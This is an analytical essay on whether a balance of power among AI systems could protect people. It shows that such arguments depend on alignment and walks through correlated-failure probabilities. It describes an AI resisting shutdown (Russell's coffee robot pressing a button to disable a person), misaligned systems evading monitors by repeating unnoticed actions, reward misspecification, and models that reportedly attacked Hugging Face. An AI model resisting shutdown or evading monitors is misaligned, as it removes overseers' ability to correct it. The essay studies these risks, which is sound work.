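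The systems defenders rely on may also be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to approved defenders with fewer safeguards, was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but the company built that model on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that giving defenders models with reduced safeguards adds risks from both misuse and misalignment.

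## Finding what the sceptic's claim assumes about alignment

A developer's chips and test scores help to protect people only if its systems serve people. Sceptics often assume that they do, simply by calling the defending systems "good" or "ours". Anyone judging the sceptic's claim needs to find that word and ask what supports the assumption.

### Two claims that sound alike

A sceptic who says AI systems will keep one another in check may mean that rivalry protects people even if every system is misaligned, because the rivals block one another for selfish reasons. This kind of protection requires no alignment, but it works only under conditions that may not last. The sceptic may instead mean that systems working for people will outmatch the rest, which requires developers to have built enough of those systems.

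Readers can usually tell which version is meant by replacing phrases such as "good AI" with "an AI system whose aims nobody knows" and checking whether the argument still works. LeCun's plan, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, to use good AI systems against rogue ones no longer works after this change, because people would have no reason to expect help from systems with unknown aims. Wu's argument that selfish rivals might block an attack on people still works.

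Some arguments also switch between the danger from bad people and the danger from bad AI systems. Later in the same interview, LeCun predicted a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI" and said that bad people would not have better technology than good people. Both AI systems here obey their owners. Good people may well have more money and engineers, but that doesn't help them if their own systems stop obeying.

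Wu makes a similar switch. No system in Wu's multi-AI competition can destroy or control another, yet Wu expects people and their allies to eliminate hostile systems and convert those that only partly serve human interests. Several allies together might do what none could alone, but people are then relying on friendly systems and on a way to change an unfriendly system's aims, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find.

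### How the assumption gets in

One critic on an online forum thinks LeCun makes the same assumption about AI in general. LeCun had written that people will stay in charge of AI systems smarter than themselves, just as politicians stay in charge of brilliant staff who don't want to replace them. The critic replied that this assumes people and their AI systems will never come into conflict, which would mean that the alignment problem either will be solved in time or never existed. The critic added that dictators often start out as somebody's capable assistant.

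Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also explicitly depends on alignment. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers a failure to align AI systems the most important. For example, suppose developers can build powerful AI systems, but only ones whose sole goal is to find prime numbers. Someone who shares that goal gains a great deal by building one. People with other goals can't copy that strategy, because their systems would spend their resources on prime numbers too. Even if they owned 90 per cent of the computers, they would have no reason to expect 90 per cent of the influence over the future.

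LeCun put the case for a defending system most directly in a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. He listed five protections against a badly designed superintelligent machine:

1. The machine has no reason to protect itself once it has finished its task.
2. Its builders can include safeguards in its objective.
3. They can add more safeguards if it behaves badly.
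4. People can attack it physically.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Only the fifth is a balance-of-power argument, and it depends on the second and third. Without working safeguards, the second machine would be another badly designed superintelligence. If engineers got the first machine's objective wrong for reasons they didn't understand, they could easily repeat the mistake.

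A specialised machine might be easier to make safe, since a program that only disconnects computers has fewer ways to go wrong. But an opponent with general abilities could act outside the machine's specialty, perhaps by persuading the staff to turn the machine off.

### Why the chances of failure should not be multiplied

Someone who hears about several protections may estimate the risk that all of them fail by multiplying their individual chances of failure. If each of LeCun's five protections had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all five would fail together about 0.24 per cent of the time. That figure greatly understates the danger if one mistake can defeat several of them.

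An example with two protections shows the error. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that most powerful AI systems are misaligned, and a 30 per cent chance that a balance of power fails to protect people. Multiplying these figures gives a 6 per cent chance of both. But that is right only if the balance is equally likely to fail whether or not most systems are misaligned, which is hard to believe if systems that serve humans are supposed to provide the protection.

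The table imagines 100 equally likely futures.

| | Number of futures | Failures of the balance, if unrelated to misalignment | Failures of the balance, if misalignment makes them likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | 20 | 6 (30%) | 18 (90%) |
| No broad misalignment | 80 | 24 (30%) | 12 (15%) |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The balance fails in 30 futures either way, but the chance of broad misalignment and a failed balance together is 18 per cent in the last column, three times the result of multiplying the two original figures. A sceptic could be right about both figures and still badly underestimate the joint risk, because they are compatible with any value from zero to 20 per cent.

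The sceptic should instead multiply the chance of broad misalignment by the chance that the balance would fail if most systems were misaligned. If broad misalignment has a 20 per cent chance, someone who expects selfish rivals to protect people half the time would get 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations.

### Most systems rather than all of them

Sceptics can fairly reply that their claim doesn't require every system to serve people. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay by a Harvard professor, argues that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." Its example is Kim Jong Un, whom it calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and who is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. It also accepts that someone could instruct an AI system to do as much harm as possible, but denies that disaster would necessarily follow.

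The reply is partly right. In an even contest, a majority of human-serving systems could stop a misaligned minority, so demanding proof that no system will ever fail is asking too much. But the sceptic still has to show that most of the capability will be on people's side. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* acknowledges this difficulty, arguing that AI safety will not take care of itself and that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow their instructions reliably when an adversary controls some of what they read.

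Kim is also an easier case than a misaligned AI system might be. The governments that deter him consist of people, and he presumably wants to stay alive. Retaliation might be less of a threat to a system with copies in many countries.

Developers would also have to keep succeeding at alignment as they built new systems. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* pointed out that aligning the first very capable system is not enough. Every later system must also avoid catastrophic misalignment or be stopped by existing systems that are aligned well enough for people to use them this way. The commenter thought this might work but did not find it very safe.

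### What a balance does about isolated failures

A sceptic who accepts the need for alignment can still argue that a balance of power makes occasional failures much less dangerous. Suppose every powerful system has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. If one system dominates, people face a 5 per cent risk. If there are ten equal systems that fail independently, and people need at least six to be aligned, the risk is only about 0.006 per cent, because at least five would have to fail.

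This advantage applies only to independent failures. If a flaw shared by all ten systems accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points, the overall risk cannot fall below 2 per cent, however many systems there are.

A strong advantage for attackers can make the balance worse than a single system. Suppose there are ten equally capable systems, and stopping each misaligned one takes nine that serve humans. Nine can then stop one misaligned system, but eight cannot stop two. If each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two of the ten are misaligned is about 8.6 per cent, compared with a 5 per cent chance that a single system would be. People might still prefer ten systems, since a single one would give its owner enormous power, but the extra systems would not make them safer from misalignment.

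### Control where alignment fails

The sceptic can also rely on controlled systems, which don't have to be aligned. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives a reason to think people could detect misbehaviour. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection every time they ask. The same reasoning could apply to a misaligned system planning an attack. If the attack needs 200 steps, and monitors have an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing each, the system has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

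In practice, the chances of detection may not be independent. A system that finds one kind of action the monitors never notice can repeat it 200 times. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also suggests that safety could require more computing power for monitoring than for the work itself, which would raise the share of all capability that defenders need.

There is also little evidence yet that people could control much more capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people who dismiss the danger have no method that demonstrably controls even today's advanced general-purpose systems. He doesn't conclude that such a method is impossible, and he wants scientists and society to make a massive effort to find one. Control is therefore a real alternative to alignment, but a sceptic who relies on it needs evidence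 that it will work during a conflict.

### A separate case that alignment is achievable

An argument can rest on a premise without being circular. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe assumes that its steel is strong, but can test the steel separately. Similarly, a sceptic can first argue that developers will align most powerful systems, and then argue that those systems will stop the unaligned ones. *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?*, a sympathetic commentary on LeCun, states the first step openly when it describes him as confident that people will solve alignment before AI becomes too intelligent.

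The reasoning becomes circular if the sceptic uses the balance of power to answer doubts about alignment itself. Suppose a critic doubts that anyone can align very powerful systems, and the sceptic replies that other AI systems will stop any that go wrong. If the critic then asks why those other systems would help people, the sceptic can't simply answer that their developers will have aligned them, because the critic doubts that developers can do this.

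LeCun separately argues that a desire to dominate has to be built into an intelligent creature. He says chimpanzees and baboons have it because they are social animals, while orangutans, which are almost as smart as people, don't. In comments quoted in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he adds that developers will "obviously design them to not do so", meaning design AI systems not to take over.

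In the 2019 debate, Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. In a simple mathematical model, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although the robot has no desire for power and no survival instinct. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. But the critics argue that even clever engineers may not know which safeguards will work.

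The orangutan is therefore evidence that intelligence doesn't always come with an urge to dominate, but engineers can't learn from it how to build a powerful system that lacks one. A reader of Muehlhauser's blog thought that LeCun had in mind an AI system that wants to rule the world, while Russell feared a badly designed one that causes harm by accident, like a virus escaping from a laboratory. People could not rely on either kind of system to defend them.

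LeCun's proposed design also leaves an important part unfinished. According to *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone first solves a hard technical problem with the part that plays roughly the role of inborn drives in people. If engineers trained that part on human judgements of whether people in videos seem happy and grateful, the system might give its highest score to people strapped to beds and given heroin, who keep thanking it for the drug. LeCun described this part only briefly, so the critique rests on a guess about how he would build it. A better version may exist, but a sceptic can't count it as evidence until it has been written down.

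LeCun doesn't claim that alignment will be simple, but in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* he repeats his comparison with aircraft engineering and says that treating the problem as unsolvable is "extremely premature". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment is impossible. However, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* draws a less comforting lesson from aviation. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but reducing deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred took 50 years. AI developers may have much less time, and they have no single measure of success like a safe landing.

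LeCun falls back on the claim that if nobody can make AI designs safe, "we won't deploy them". A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* says this differs from claiming that there is no threat. It assumes that people will see the threat and stop, which depends on how much warning they get and whether companies such as Meta would really stop. Every developer able to build a dangerous system would have to make the same choice. A sceptic who relies on this claim should therefore support tests that could reveal the danger and institutions that could halt development.

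LeCun's case depends mostly on alignment being achievable, though that doesn't make it circular. If he is right about alignment, a balance of power can deal with the few systems that go wrong, but otherwise few systems will be defending people. The balance therefore can't serve as a second, independent reason to expect safety.

### When alignment is not enough

In the table of 100 futures, the balance could fail even without broad misalignment. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains one way this might happen. Herd expects the leaders of AI projects to build systems that follow their orders, because such leaders like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. As more people acquire these systems, each owner has to worry that another will attack first.

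Herd compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose two owners can each attack or hold off. If both hold off, each ends up with 50 units. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 90 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

The conclusion changes if the victim can strike back. If retaliation left a lone attacker with only 10 units, each owner would do better not to attack as long as the other didn't. Herd's argument therefore depends heavily on whether a surprise attack could disarm everyone else. He notes that nuclear-armed states have avoided such a war so far, but there are only nine of them.

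After discussing the essay with readers, Herd accepted that people might survive for a time if a few governments controlled a handful of systems, but he did not think this could last indefinitely. Suppose each owner has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of launching a successful attack in any year. With nine owners, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.9 per cent a year, or 36 per cent over 50 years. With 1,000 owners, it is about 63 per cent in the first year alone. Giving powerful AI to more people therefore adds to this danger unless the other systems can reliably stop an attack.

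Herd hopes that the first people to control such systems will agree to stop others from developing them and to share the benefits widely. He also considers a coalition of AI systems that would watch for new ones. Either arrangement would restrict the free competition the sceptic relies on.

Obedient systems could also remove the protection people get when soldiers and officials refuse their rulers' orders. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* recommends that AI systems follow detailed rules instead of their own view of the greater good. It acknowledges that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and accepts that loss so that people, rather than AI systems, decide when to break the rules. But people would then depend even more on who gives the orders.

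LeCun would add a guardrail that stops a system from obeying people who want to hurt others, "within limits". He wants open-source systems to come with a minimum set of such guardrails that each community can add to. But someone who can retrain a system to add a guardrail may also be able to remove one.

Even well-meaning owners could lose if attack is much easier than defence. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that a threat to humanity's existence may remain "even if alignment would technically be solved". In a comment on their essay, Herd says the defences they propose might improve safety for months or years, but calls them a stopgap against truly superhuman AI. Otto replies that there is no agreement on whether attack or defence would win, so people should prepare for both.

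Some defences would also require people to give up control. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes considers using friendly systems that people cannot correct. These systems could act without waiting for permission, but if their makers had misjudged their aims, nobody could fix the mistake.

### Questions to ask

These questions should bring out what a particular version of the claim assumes:

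1. Would the argument still work if nobody knew what the defending AI systems wanted?
2. Does the danger come from bad people with obedient systems, or from systems that nobody controls?
3. How much of the most important capability has to serve people, and what evidence is there that it would do so in a conflict?
4. If most powerful systems turned out to be misaligned, how likely would the balance be to fail?
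5. How great an advantage could attackers have before the defence failed?
6. What would stop someone from ordering an obedient system to attack?
7. If developers could not make their systems safe in time, who would stop them from using those systems anyway?
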